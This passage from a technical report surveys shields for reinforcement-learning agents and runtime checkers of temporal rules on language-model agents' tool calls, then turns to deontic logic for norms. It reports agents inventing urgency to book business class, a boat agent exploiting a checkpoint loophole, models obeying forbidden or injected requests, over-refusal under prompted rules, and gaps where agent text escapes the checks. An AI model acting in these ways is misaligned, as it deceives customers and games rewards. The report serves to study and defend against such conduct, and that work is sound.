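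When a shield corrects actions, the designer has to decide what the learning program records for an action that the agent proposed but never performed. At distance 2 with three units, the robot proposes moving away and the shield moves it back. The program can either record a penalty for moving away or credit that action with the reward that moving back earned. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both options. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The program can then update its estimates for several actions after one step.

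In the experiments, each shield took at most two seconds to compute. A robot in a small grid world had to visit coloured regions without crashing or lingering on a bomb, and the regions had to be visited in order. Only unshielded robots earned negative rewards, and large penalties for violations kept an unshielded robot from reaching the maximum reward. With a shield, a simulated car learned more quickly to drive around a block and never crashed, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the score.

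Recent experiments extend these results to continuous movement, where engineers usually call a shield a safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations during training on two simulated tasks, with five runs each. The filter predicts each action's consequences before allowing it. On one task, the filtered agent also earned a much higher return than a standard unfiltered algorithm. Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits predicted constraint violations at each update, earned little return within the training budget.

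### Conditions on the past instead of a game

The game is unnecessary if the designer already knows when each action is permissible. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which the designer writes one pure-past LTL formula for each action. The agent may take an action only if its formula holds on the trace so far. In the shop example, the formula for "open order" is O identified, and the formula for "file return" is ¬filed S confirmed.

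The mask needs no model of the environment, and because its formulas are about the past, it can need far less memory than a shield synthesised from a formula about the future. However, the designer has to do the planning. In the water tank mask, the formula for opening the valve begins with level ≤ 93, a number that solving the game would otherwise have produced. Varricchione and colleagues proved that masks can reproduce any shield if the masks' formulas can refer to the state of the abstraction.

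In one experiment, a robot served four party guests and was not allowed to give alcohol to children or serve anyone the same kind of item twice. The robot could not tell children from adults or remember whom it had served, but the mask had both pieces of information and made it impossible for the robot to break the rules. A comparison robot, which had no mask but received extra rewards for keeping the rules, broke them a median of 164.5 times per run of 4,000 episodes and learned the task more slowly.

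In another experiment, a boat was meant to complete laps of a course but could also collect reward by going back and forth over a checkpoint. An agent without the mask did this, and it scored 0 on performance because its forward and backward moves cancelled out. The mask allowed each direction of travel only after the appropriate checkpoints, and the masked agent learned to sail proper laps. The mask worked because its designers knew about the loophole and wrote a rule against it.

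### Accepting a small risk

The robot that never leaves its charger shows why a worst-case shield is sometimes useless. A probabilistic shield uses transition probabilities and blocks an action only if it is too risky. In Pranger and Könighofer's definition, the risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · P_min(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P_min(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield allows the actions whose risk is at most a threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

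Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose a shield allows any action with at most a 1% chance of a crash, and a drone repeatedly takes a shortcut that carries a 1% chance each time. The shield never blocks the shortcut, but the probability of a crash within 100 shortcuts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always enforce a limit on how often a rule is broken without sometimes interfering with a policy that keeps to the limit. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a harmless exit and a forbidden one, and the robot may use a forbidden exit in at most half of its runs. A policy that uses the forbidden exit in only one room stays within the limit, but a policy that uses it in both rooms exceeds the limit. When the robot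 heads for the forbidden exit in one room, the shield cannot tell what it would have done in the other. Blocking the exit would interfere with a policy that uses only that forbidden exit, while never blocking either one would allow a policy that uses both.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that keep to the limit but block some acceptable policies. Their program starts by allowing only the safest actions. When the agent proposes a riskier one, the program computes the worst violation probability that could result from adding it to the actions already allowed, and allows it if that probability is within the limit. In the example, a shield that has allowed the forbidden exit in one room will block it in the other. The program can build the shield offline from recorded decisions or online as the agent acts. The table shows results for a simulated delivery drone with a limit of 20%.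 The drone's policy ignored safety and, without a shield, crashed with a probability of 24%.

| Shield | Violation probability | Proposed actions allowed | Checks per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 2,700 | 1.7 MB |
| Fixed threshold per action | 24.0% | 100% | 2,600 | 1.9 MB |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% | 700 | 432 MB |
| Built from recorded decisions | 20.0% | 65.6% | 1,600 | 229 MB |

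The shield with a fixed threshold blocked no actions and exceeded the limit. The new shields let the drone act much more freely than the classical shield did, but they needed more than a hundred times as much extra memory. Even the slowest shield made 700 checks per second in a model with 1,859 states.

All of these shields need the transition probabilities. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume only that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Their program estimates a range for each probability while the agent trains, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The early shields are so cautious that the agent would never visit many harmless states, and the program would never gather data about them. The agent therefore takes a random action in 5% of steps, even if the shield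 would block it. This makes the later shields better, but safety is no longer guaranteed during training.

In one test, an agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. After training without a shield, it earned 30.35 and crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and crashed in 4.5%. With the adaptive shield, it crashed in 4% but earned only 8.27. All figures are averages over 100 repetitions.

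Another test repeats the battery problem on a larger scale. The agent had to choose between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, then follow it for 100 steps. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the riskier road and ended in an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes. With a look-ahead of 100 steps or more, this never happened. Looking further ahead normally requires a model of the environment, but Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, instead train an estimator to predict the probability that the agent will safely complete a whole option (a small policy for one stage of a task). In simulated navigation, this made training considerably safer than looking one step ahead, with equal task performance.

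### What the guarantee depends on

A shield's guarantee holds for the model, and carries over to the real environment only if the model covers everything that can happen. If the robot's corridor has a carpet on which each move uses two units of charge, a charge equal to the distance is no longer enough. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the game also counts as won once the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, since no shield can guarantee anything about behaviour that its model excludes. From then on, the shield allows every action. *ShieldNN* (2020) tests a filter designed to keep a simulated vehicle away from obstacles, and attributes the filter's remaining failures to differences between the simplified model and the vehicle's real dynamics.

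A shield with an accurate model can still leave many episodes unsafe. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports tests of robot policies with a filter that had access to an exact simulator. The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In one combination, the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of episodes were still unsafe.

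Labels can be wrong even when the model is right. If a robot at distance 2 has two units of battery left but the gauge reads four, the shield lets it move away. In the shop, the shield likewise allows an action it should block if a failed lookup is labelled *identified*.

The rule a shield enforces must be a safety property. A shield cannot enforce F *disclosed* ("eventually disclosed"), because no action makes a violation certain. If the rule sets a deadline of ten steps, the shield allows any action for the first nine and, if the agent still has not disclosed, allows only disclosure on the tenth.

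Finally, a shield needs a safe action to allow. If someone switches the robot on at distance 3 with two units, it starts outside the safe set, and no shield can guarantee its safety. In such cases, Pranger and Könighofer's shields allow the least risky actions. Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a supervisor that picks a "lesser evil" by how much of a set of norms each action violates, which raises the question of how to compare partial violations.

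### Does the agent learn the rule?

An agent trained with a shield may not learn the rule. In the earlier example of the robot at distance 2 with three units, if the shield replaces "move away" with "move back" and the program records the same reward for both, the two actions' estimated values become equal. The agent may then keep proposing to move away and run out of power once somebody removes the shield.

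A preemptive shield can leave the agent with an even worse policy. The agent never tries the blocked move, so in ordinary Q-learning that move's estimated value stays at its starting value, often 0. If each move gives a reward of −1 and the agent has not yet received any positive reward, every move it has tried has a negative estimate. If the shield were then removed, the agent would prefer the blocked move.

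Penalizing the agent for blocked actions helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers only the corrected actions, so the policy loses it when the shield is removed. An agent trained without a shield might even avoid violations better than one that has lost its shield, since it has experienced the consequences of breaking the rule.

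Training with a shield can also change behaviour that the rule does not cover. Vehicles trained with the *ShieldNN* filter hit the curb more often than those trained without it, because the filter protected them only from obstacles.

One response is to keep the shield and train the agent to work with it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots use the same filter in training and deployment, and learn strategies that seldom trigger it. Keeping the shield is also the simplest choice when each check takes little computation, as it usually does for a language-model agent's tool calls.

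Another response is to withdraw the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls during training, so that the agent increasingly experiences the negative rewards for unsafe actions. This makes sense only if violations during training are tolerable.

The agent can also learn directly from the shield's corrections. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trained groups of moving agents to reproduce a filter's output on artificial near-collision states, then ran each policy for 100 episodes without the filter. Among the policies that control acceleration, only two variants collided, both trained without this imitation step. Imitation therefore taught these agents to avoid collisions, although 100 episodes without a collision only rule out a collision rate above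 3%, at 95% confidence.

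## Enforcing temporal rules on language-model agents

Every tool call that a language-model agent makes passes through ordinary software. Since 2025, several research groups have used this to enforce temporal rules on agents without retraining them.

### Traces of tool calls

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, records each call as an event with four parts: the tool, its inputs, some facts about the tools' state just before the call, and the output. In a compliant version of Sofia Li's return, the first two events might be:

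| Time | Tool | Input | State before the call | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Find user by email | Sofia's address | | User "sofia" |
| 1 | Open order | W8855135 | The order belongs to "sofia" | Order details |

The state column holds facts that may not appear in the conversation, such as who owns an order. The tools' developers write small read-only functions to fetch these facts.

A tool call has a fixed name and typed arguments, so a few lines of code can check whether the agent opened an order, and which one. Free text is much harder to label. A customer can agree to a return by writing "yes", "go ahead" or "the second one, please", and no list of phrases covers every case. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a tool that records the customer's approval. The confirmation rule then requires only a call to that tool, so an agent that called it without asking the customer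 would still satisfy the rule.

The source of a fact also matters. Anand and colleagues found that unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason so they could book business class. In their system, MENTOR, a language model turns the original request into a structured record before the first call (for example, Toronto to Chicago, business class, not urgent). The rule about business class uses this record, so the agent's own claims don't affect it. The checker that Yu used keeps the user's messages apart from tool outputs, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot by itself count as the user's permission.

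*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system called ContrAgent that checks both an agent's tool calls and the tools' outputs. ContrAgent can withhold an output from the agent, but the tool has already run by then, so this neither stops the call nor undoes its effects.

### How Agent-C checks a call

In Agent-C's rule language, the identification rule looks like this, slightly simplified:

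Before(open_order(o), true, find_user(e), output ≠ "user not found" ∧ owner(o) = output)

The first two arguments select the calls that the rule restricts, here every call that opens an order. The last two describe the earlier call that must exist, which is a lookup that succeeded and returned the order's owner. A program translates the rule into first-order logic, which adds "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) to propositional logic:

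∀t [ tool(t) = open_order → ∃t′ < t ( tool(t′) = find_user ∧ output(t′) ≠ "user not found" ∧ output(t′) = owner(order(t)) ) ]

The last condition ties the lookup to the order, so the shop no longer needs the separate rule G ¬foreign. The language also has *After*, which requires a later call, and *Seq*, which requires two calls in a given order. *Forall* and *Exists* express conditions on single calls. The language has no equivalent of X, so it cannot require one call to immediately follow another.

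Each call then goes through the following steps:

1. The language model generates a tool call.
2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and writes the extended trace as a formula that fixes what happened at each time.
3. Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for a finite continuation of the trace that satisfies all the rules.
4. If there is one, the tool runs and its output joins the trace.
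5. If there is none, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

If the agent tries to open Sofia's order at time 0, the rule requires a lookup at some time before 0. No continuation can meet this requirement, so Agent-C discards the call. If the lookup came first, the rule already holds at time 1 and the agent opens the order.

Agent-C allows an action if at least one compliant continuation exists, so it is more permissive than a shield computed against a hostile environment. Suppose the agent must send a receipt after each refund, but may send one only after it has found the customer's address. Agent-C allows the agent to issue the refund before finding the address, because a later lookup might succeed. If the shop has no address on file, the agent can then no longer comply. A worst-case shield would block the refund until the agent had the address.

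When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the check again. If a receipt is still missing, the run ends with an error status. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally complies with the rules, assuming that no other process changes the tools' data during the run. The proof does not cover runs that end in an error.

Agent-C replaces a discarded call in one of two ways, depending on its access to the model. If the model is open, Agent-C deletes only the text of the call and samples again, with a penalty that discourages the same violation. It must resend the whole prompt if the model is closed. After a set number of failures, it gives the agent an error message that lists possible reasons. In a test with the small open model Qwen3-8B, both methods achieved 100% conformance. Resampling only the call gave a success rate of 42.1% on retail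 tasks, while resending the prompt gave 36.5% and used about two-thirds more output text.

### What the tests of Agent-C measured

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, and added 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of runs that kept all the rules, and utility is the share that kept them and completed the task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% and utility from 71.8% to 75.2%. For GPT-5, it raised conformance from 83.7% to 100% and utility from 66.1% to 70.6%.

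The 100% score measures compliance with the rules as Kamath and colleagues wrote them, and their proof predicts it. If a written rule leaves out part of the shop's policy, an agent can break that part and still score 100%.

The figures without Agent-C combine ordinary and adversarial tasks, and the models behaved very differently on the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules on 93.0% of ordinary retail tasks and 70.0% of ordinary airline tasks. Of the 17 adversarial retail tasks, it followed the rules on only 23.5% and carried out the harmful request on 29.4%.

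The utility gain is smaller than it looks. The headline figures don't match the average of the separate retail and airline results, which, weighted by number of tasks, rises from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. A run that breaks a rule counts as a failure, so some of the gain may come from runs in which the agent would have completed the task without the check, but broken a rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models break such rules without a check.

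### AgentSpec and DynaGuard

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a simpler rule language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a payment (trigger) and the amount exceeds a threshold (condition), the system asks the user to confirm (response). DynaGuard, the second model in Sofia Li's case, is a language model trained to judge whether an agent is following a policy written in English.

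Kamath and colleagues compared both with Agent-C on the ordinary tasks, using the open model Qwen3-32B as the agent. They wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves.

| Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
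| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

With DynaGuard, the agent's retail conformance more than doubled, but it completed far fewer tasks. AgentSpec failed to enforce some limits on cancelling flights, although its airline utility was slightly higher than Agent-C's. An ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 494 with DynaGuard and 333 without a guard.

A more general reason to check temporal rules with a program is that an automaton's accuracy does not depend on the distance between relevant events, the number of rules or the number of propositions. When *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) asked language models to judge whether complete traces satisfied temporal rules, their accuracy fell as each of these increased.

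### Systems from 2026

The main systems of 2026 differ in how much they leave to a language model. ContrAgent translates LTLf formulas into automata and labels calls with fixed programs. MENTOR also starts from temporal formulas, but adds conditions on call arguments and solves a game to find which calls are still safe. AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez) uses a first-order version of LTL. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) instead turns the policy into a workflow graph, and a language model tracks the conversation's position in the graph.

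| System | Rules | Checker | Point of enforcement | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | First-order temporal rules | Z3 | Before a call runs | Runs that end normally comply |
| AgentSpec | Trigger, condition, response | Fixed program | Before an action | No proof for whole runs |
| DynaGuard | English policy | Language model | Before a call runs | None |
| ContrAgent | LTLf formulas | Automata | Before a call runs, and on its output | Calls that it finds in breach do not run |
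| MENTOR | LTLf formulas and argument conditions | Game solution and Z3, with some labels from a language model | While the model writes a call, and before it runs | Forbidden calls do not run if formulas and labels are right |
| AgentLTL | First-order LTL | Fixed program | Before a call runs | None in its milder mode, where a repeated call goes through |
| PolicyGuide | Workflow graph | Language model | At each customer message, and at the first unauthorised change | None: a repeated call goes through |

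Blocking a call doesn't tell the agent what to do next. In Anand and colleagues' experiments, agents under AgentSpec, DynaGuard and a third guard often kept repeating the same blocked call. MENTOR names a call that would make progress and prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is missing. With open models, it can also set the probability of forbidden tool names to zero and raise that of useful ones as the model writes. This helped the weak model Llama 3.1, which sometimes could not follow written advice.

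Anand and colleagues counted a task as solved only if all five runs succeeded. The open model Gemma 4 solved 16% of 57 retail tasks without a guard, 19% with either AgentSpec or DynaGuard, and 40% with MENTOR. They also tested two newer commercial models. MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini from 21% to 40% on the retail tasks and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 55% to 64% on airline tasks, but the model's increase from 23% to 26% on retail tasks was within the margin of error.

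Ending an agent's run after repeated violations can reduce compliance below its level without enforcement. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven open models on synthetic tasks in two enforcement modes. The milder mode blocks a violating call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it. The stricter mode ends the run after three violations of the same rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average compliance score of 0.596 without enforcement, 0.867 in the milder mode and 0.530 in the stricter one. The stricter mode lowered the score because an agent cannot recover after its run has ended. The milder mode raised the scores of five of the seven models and slightly lowered those of the other two, which already complied well.

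An external check helps most when there are many rules. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on 280 customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. ContrAgent grew out of open-source software from a company where two of them work. Without any guidance, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks but held back on only 32% of the forbidden ones. With the rules in its prompt, it held back on 94% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of the permitted ones, because it refused too often. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% of the permitted tasks and held back on 98% of the forbidden ones. On tasks with ten or more rules, agents with the rules in their prompt completed only 18% of what was permitted, while agents under ContrAgent completed at least 77%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a current one might cope better with a long list of rules.

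PolicyGuide reports results for the larger GPT 5.4, discussed below. None of these experiments tested a model as strong as the leading ones of late 2026.

### Temporal rules as training rewards

A developer can also train an agent on the checker's verdicts. The evidence for this is thin, and it comes from small models.

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B on a reward that includes temporal formulas. Each task has a set of weighted rules, and the compliance score is

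C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all the rules).

The reward is 0.5C + 0.25A + 0.25D, where A measures whether the answer is correct and D measures how close the run is to a reference run. Suppose the shop had ten equally weighted rules, and an agent skipped the lookup but did everything else right. C would be 0.9 because the agent kept nine of the ten rules, A would be 1, and D would be e⁻¹, or about 0.37, because one call is missing. The reward would be about 0.79 instead of 1, so training would favour the compliant run. However, a breach only lowers the reward, so an agent can make up for a serious one by keeping many minor rules.

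The model trained on 300 examples, with 16 runs of each. On a benchmark of 360 harder tasks, its average compliance score rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its accuracy from 13.4% to 57.2%. On 39 tasks with two patterns that were not in the training data, compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and accuracy from 7.7% to 46.2%, so the model had learned something more general than a fixed order of calls.

All the tools performed simple integer arithmetic, and the researchers derived each task's rules from its reference run. The other two parts of the reward also favoured correct procedure, so the experiment does not show how much the temporal formulas contributed. Accuracy stayed at 0% on one pattern, which had branches inside nested loops.

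Yu's experiments are closer to realistic work, but the rules are preconditions on single calls rather than temporal formulas. The training tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain hidden malicious instructions. The agent, Qwen3-8B, attempts each task four times, and the checker sorts the runs into good examples, which succeed without violations, and bad examples, which contain a violation and are cut off just after the forbidden call. Training then makes the good examples more probable relative to the bad, rather than optimising the reward u − λv directly.

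Training on only 113 such pairs reduced the share of runs with violations on held-out tasks from 37.2% to 10.3%, and the rate of successful attacks from 12.4% to 0.5%. When the bad examples were failed runs without violations, 31.9% of runs still broke a rule, so the improvement depended on the checker's verdicts. The overall share of completed tasks did not fall. But on travel tasks that required the agent to make a change, such as a booking, success fell from 64.3% to 0% in the one training run with separate figures. The agent may comply on these tasks partly because it has stopped making the tool calls they require.

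Yu recommends keeping the checker on after training. During training, the share of runs in which the checker intervened fell from 39.2% to 8.8%.

### What the agent says

These systems control what the agent does through its tools but have much less control over what it writes. Anand and colleagues say that MENTOR does not suit settings where the agent has to talk with people. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 models in AgentDojo and found that 82% of those ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the text of its reply.

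Some procedures take place mostly in conversation. When a phone customer has a connection problem, the agent has to diagnose it, tell the customer which setting to change and then check the result, and it may do all this without making a tool call that a guard could block. Kang and colleagues estimate that 54% of the requirements in a telecom policy concern the order of steps, compared with about 4% to 5% in the retail and airline policies, where most prerequisites can be checked when the agent proposes a tool call.

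PolicyGuide advises an agent at every customer message. In a test on 114 telecom tasks, a GPT 5.4 agent solved 61% with PolicyGuide, 19% without a guard, and 20% when a language model checked each call that changed data. A task counted as solved only if all four runs succeeded.

A program can check some facts about text without understanding it. The τ²-bench policies forbid writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, and ContrAgent found that 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke this rule. Elkoussy and Perez tested a rule that every file name, identifier and number in an answer must appear in some tool's output. A refusal passes automatically because it contains nothing to check. An answer can also mention the right names and still make unsupported claims about them, so the rule accepted 20.9% of answers as grounded, while a language-model judge accepted only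 6.4%.

The shop's agent could tell a customer that it has issued a refund without making any call, and this would break no rule about calls. The formula H(claimed_refund → O refunded) forbids such a statement, but someone has to write a labelling function that recognises every way of claiming a refund. Honesty also depends on more than whether a statement matches the record of calls.

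## Obligations, permissions and exceptions

So far, a rule has been a formula that a trace either satisfies or violates. Human rules of conduct, which lawyers and philosophers call norms, are more complex because they describe how somebody ought to act and stay in force after somebody breaks them. For example, an agent that has opened one order without identifying the customer must still identify her before opening the next.

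Norms also affect one another. Suppose the shop adds three rules:

- The agent may open an order without a lookup if the police present a warrant. This is an exception to the identification rule.
- If somebody reports that a product is on fire, the agent must open the order at once to find the safety instructions. This conflicts with the identification rule when the caller is unidentified.
- If the agent has opened an order too early, it must report this to a supervisor in the next step. Only a violation brings this rule into force, so it is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

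Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It usually writes obligation as O, but O already means "once" in pure-past LTL, so this report uses Ob(p | q) for "when q holds, p is obligatory". A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, Ob(¬p | q). An agent has a weak permission to do p when q holds if no norm then obliges it not to, written ¬Ob(¬p | q). A strong permission is itself a norm that makes an exception to a prohibition, like the rule about warrants.

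Constitutive norms only define terms. The norm "a matching name and zip code counts as identification" imposes no obligation, but it helps determine whether the agent has kept the identification rule. In the shop, the labelling function supplies these definitions.

In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), a special issue of the Journal of Applied Logics, Alechina, Dastani and Logan distinguish regimentation, which makes violations impossible, from sanctions, which follow a violation. A shield regiments a norm, and a fine in a reward machine is a sanction. If regimentation were perfect, contrary-to-duty obligations, which take effect when another obligation is violated, would never apply. They matter when a norm can't be kept in every situation, or when prevention fails.

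### A privacy law in temporal logic

Computer scientists have disagreed about whether temporal logic can handle norms at all. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that it might not be suitable, using a fictional privacy act with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court's authorisation.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the charge of collecting it.
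3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Let A mean that a company collects personal information, B that it destroys this information unread, C that a court has authorised the collection, and D that the company collects medical information. The act sorts the possible cases as follows:

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| C | Compliant |
| No C, no A, no D | Compliant |
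| No C, A followed by B, no D | Weakly compliant: the company has made up for a violation |
| No C, A without B | Violation |
| No C, D | Violation |

To express this in LTL, Governatori translated "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens". He had a reason for the second choice. In deontic logic, something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, and in LTL, F p is true if G ¬p is not. He arrived at four formulas:

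- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B), where ¬A ⊗ B means that A never happens, or that it happens and B happens then or later
- N2: C → F A
- N3: G ¬A → G ¬D
- N4: F A → F D

Suppose a company without authorisation collects both kinds of information at step 1 and destroys the personal information at step 2. All four formulas are true. N1 holds because the company destroyed the information, N2 because there was no authorisation, N3 because A happened, and N4 because D happened. Yet the company broke the law by collecting medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed that the company had broken the law.

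Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the four formulas and not in LTL. N2 makes a court's authorisation imply that the company will collect the information, which is not what permission means. N3 stops restricting medical information as soon as the company collects any personal information, legally or not. They described the three kinds of trace directly instead (the first formula is slightly shortened):

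- fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))
- weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

Every trace satisfies exactly one of these. The company's trace satisfies the third, because it collected medical information without authorisation. Alechina and colleagues add that a real law would set a time limit for destroying the data.

Governatori had expected this reply and conceded that his example shows only that one formalisation fails, and that somebody could describe the lawful traces by hand. He considered this useless, because people would first have to do the hard part, which is working out which norms apply when. The objection has some force. In the act, permission to collect medical information depends on permission to collect personal information, but the three formulas contain only the result, that both require C. If parliament also allowed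 collection with the customer's consent, somebody would have to notice that the conditions for both A and D change, whereas in a deontic logic they would only have to add one permission.

### Why no LTL formula means "obligatory"

In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues distinguished two ways of representing norms in LTL that the dispute had mixed up. An explicit representation is an LTL operator that behaves like "it is obligatory that", and Governatori's formulas are attempts at this. An implicit representation is a formula that describes the traces on which nobody violates the norm, as the formulas of Alechina and colleagues do.

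Neufeld and colleagues gave a proof that explicit representation is impossible. Suppose there were an LTL formula φ(p, q) that met two conditions:

- φ(p, q) directly represents the statement "p is obligatory when q".
- A trace satisfies φ(p, q) if and only if it complies with that obligation.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take any obligation that some trace t complies with. By the condition on compliance, t satisfies φ(p, q).
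2. Since φ(p, q) represents "p is obligatory when q", its negation ¬φ(p, q) represents "p is not obligatory when q".
3. That statement is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so t complies with it.
4. Therefore t also satisfies ¬φ(p, q), which is a contradiction.

The last step is open to question. It relies on ¬φ(p, q) being true because t complies with the permission, but the condition that links compliance to truth mentions only obligations. If that condition covers nothing else, the contradiction doesn't follow. For example, G(q → p) is true on exactly the traces that comply with the obligation, and its negation, F(q ∧ ¬p), is true on exactly the traces that violate it. These are consistent, but F(q ∧ ¬p) doesn't mean "p is not obligatory". So the proof needs the stronger assumption that truth matches compliance for permissions as well as obligations.

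The same conclusion follows from a simpler argument that doesn't need this assumption. An agent could produce the trace {opened}, {resolved} in a shop that has the identification rule or in one that doesn't. The value of an LTL formula depends only on the trace, so every formula has the same value in both shops, although identification is obligatory in only one. Hence no formula over these labels can express that the obligation exists. A designer could add a label such as *rule in force*, but then the labelling function would determine what is obligatory.

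In logics with a true operator for obligation, whether an obligation holds depends on more than one trace. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use one in which an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it acts optimally, so its obligations depend on the alternatives open to it. These obligations can include probabilities, such as "reach the goal and avoid the pit with a probability of at least 0.5". Their algorithm raises an agent's reward step by step while satisfying such a constraint. It may stop at a policy that is only better than similar ones, and it doesn't yet handle conflicts between norms.

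### Formulas for compliance and violation

Implicit representation is enough for checking and training agents. A compliance specification is a formula true of exactly the traces that comply with a norm, and a violation specification is its negation. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives both for three types of obligation. In the table, q triggers the obligation, p is what it requires and d is a deadline.

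| Type | Example | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate: p whenever q | Include a reference number whenever you file a return | G(q → p) | F(q ∧ ¬p) |
| Maintenance: p at every step from q to d | After a customer asks for privacy, mention no order details until she lifts the request | G(q → (d R p)) | F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) |
| Achievement: p at least once from q on, before d | After opening the wrong order, tell the customer before you close the conversation | G(q → (p R ¬d)) | F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) |

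Under the release operator R, a maintenance obligation still applies at the step where the deadline falls, but an achievement obligation requires the agent to act before that step. Telling the customer in the same step as closing the conversation is therefore too late. If the deadline never comes, the agent can't violate an achievement obligation, so a conversation that breaks off without the label *closed* would count as compliant even if the agent never told the customer. To prevent this, the labelling function should add that label at the end of every conversation.

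An exception can go into the condition of the formula. The identification rule with an exception for warrants is

H((opened ∧ ¬warrant) → O identified),

where O has its old meaning, "once". This becomes tedious when there are many norms with different priorities. In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues therefore let a program write the formula. The designer states the norms in defeasible deontic logic, where a rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it. The program goes through every possible label set and asks a theorem prover which obligations apply. If an obligation applies and the label set doesn't fulfil it, the program adds a clause to the formula that forbids this label set.

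This answers part of Governatori's objection, since a program now works out which norms apply. The program takes time to run, because n propositions have 2ⁿ label sets, or about a million for n = 20, but it has to run only once, before training.

The method had trouble with norms about actions, because its labels described only states. To forbid cutting down a tree, the program had to forbid being at a tree in one step and at loose wood in the next. This would also forbid walking from a tree to a neighbouring spot where wood was already lying. The 2024 version avoids the problem by letting labels include the agent's latest action.

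### When one formula loses an obligation

Designers usually combine rules with "and". As Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compliance*, describe the practice for business rules, a trace is compliant if it satisfies the conjunction of all the formulas. This loses contrary-to-duty obligations. Let *early* mean that the agent has just opened an order too early, and *reported* that it has just told a supervisor. The two rules together are

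G ¬early ∧ G(early → X reported).

This formula is equivalent to G ¬early. If the agent never opens an order too early, the second part is automatically true. If it does, the whole formula is false whether the agent then reports its mistake or hides it, so training on this formula gives the agent no reason to report.

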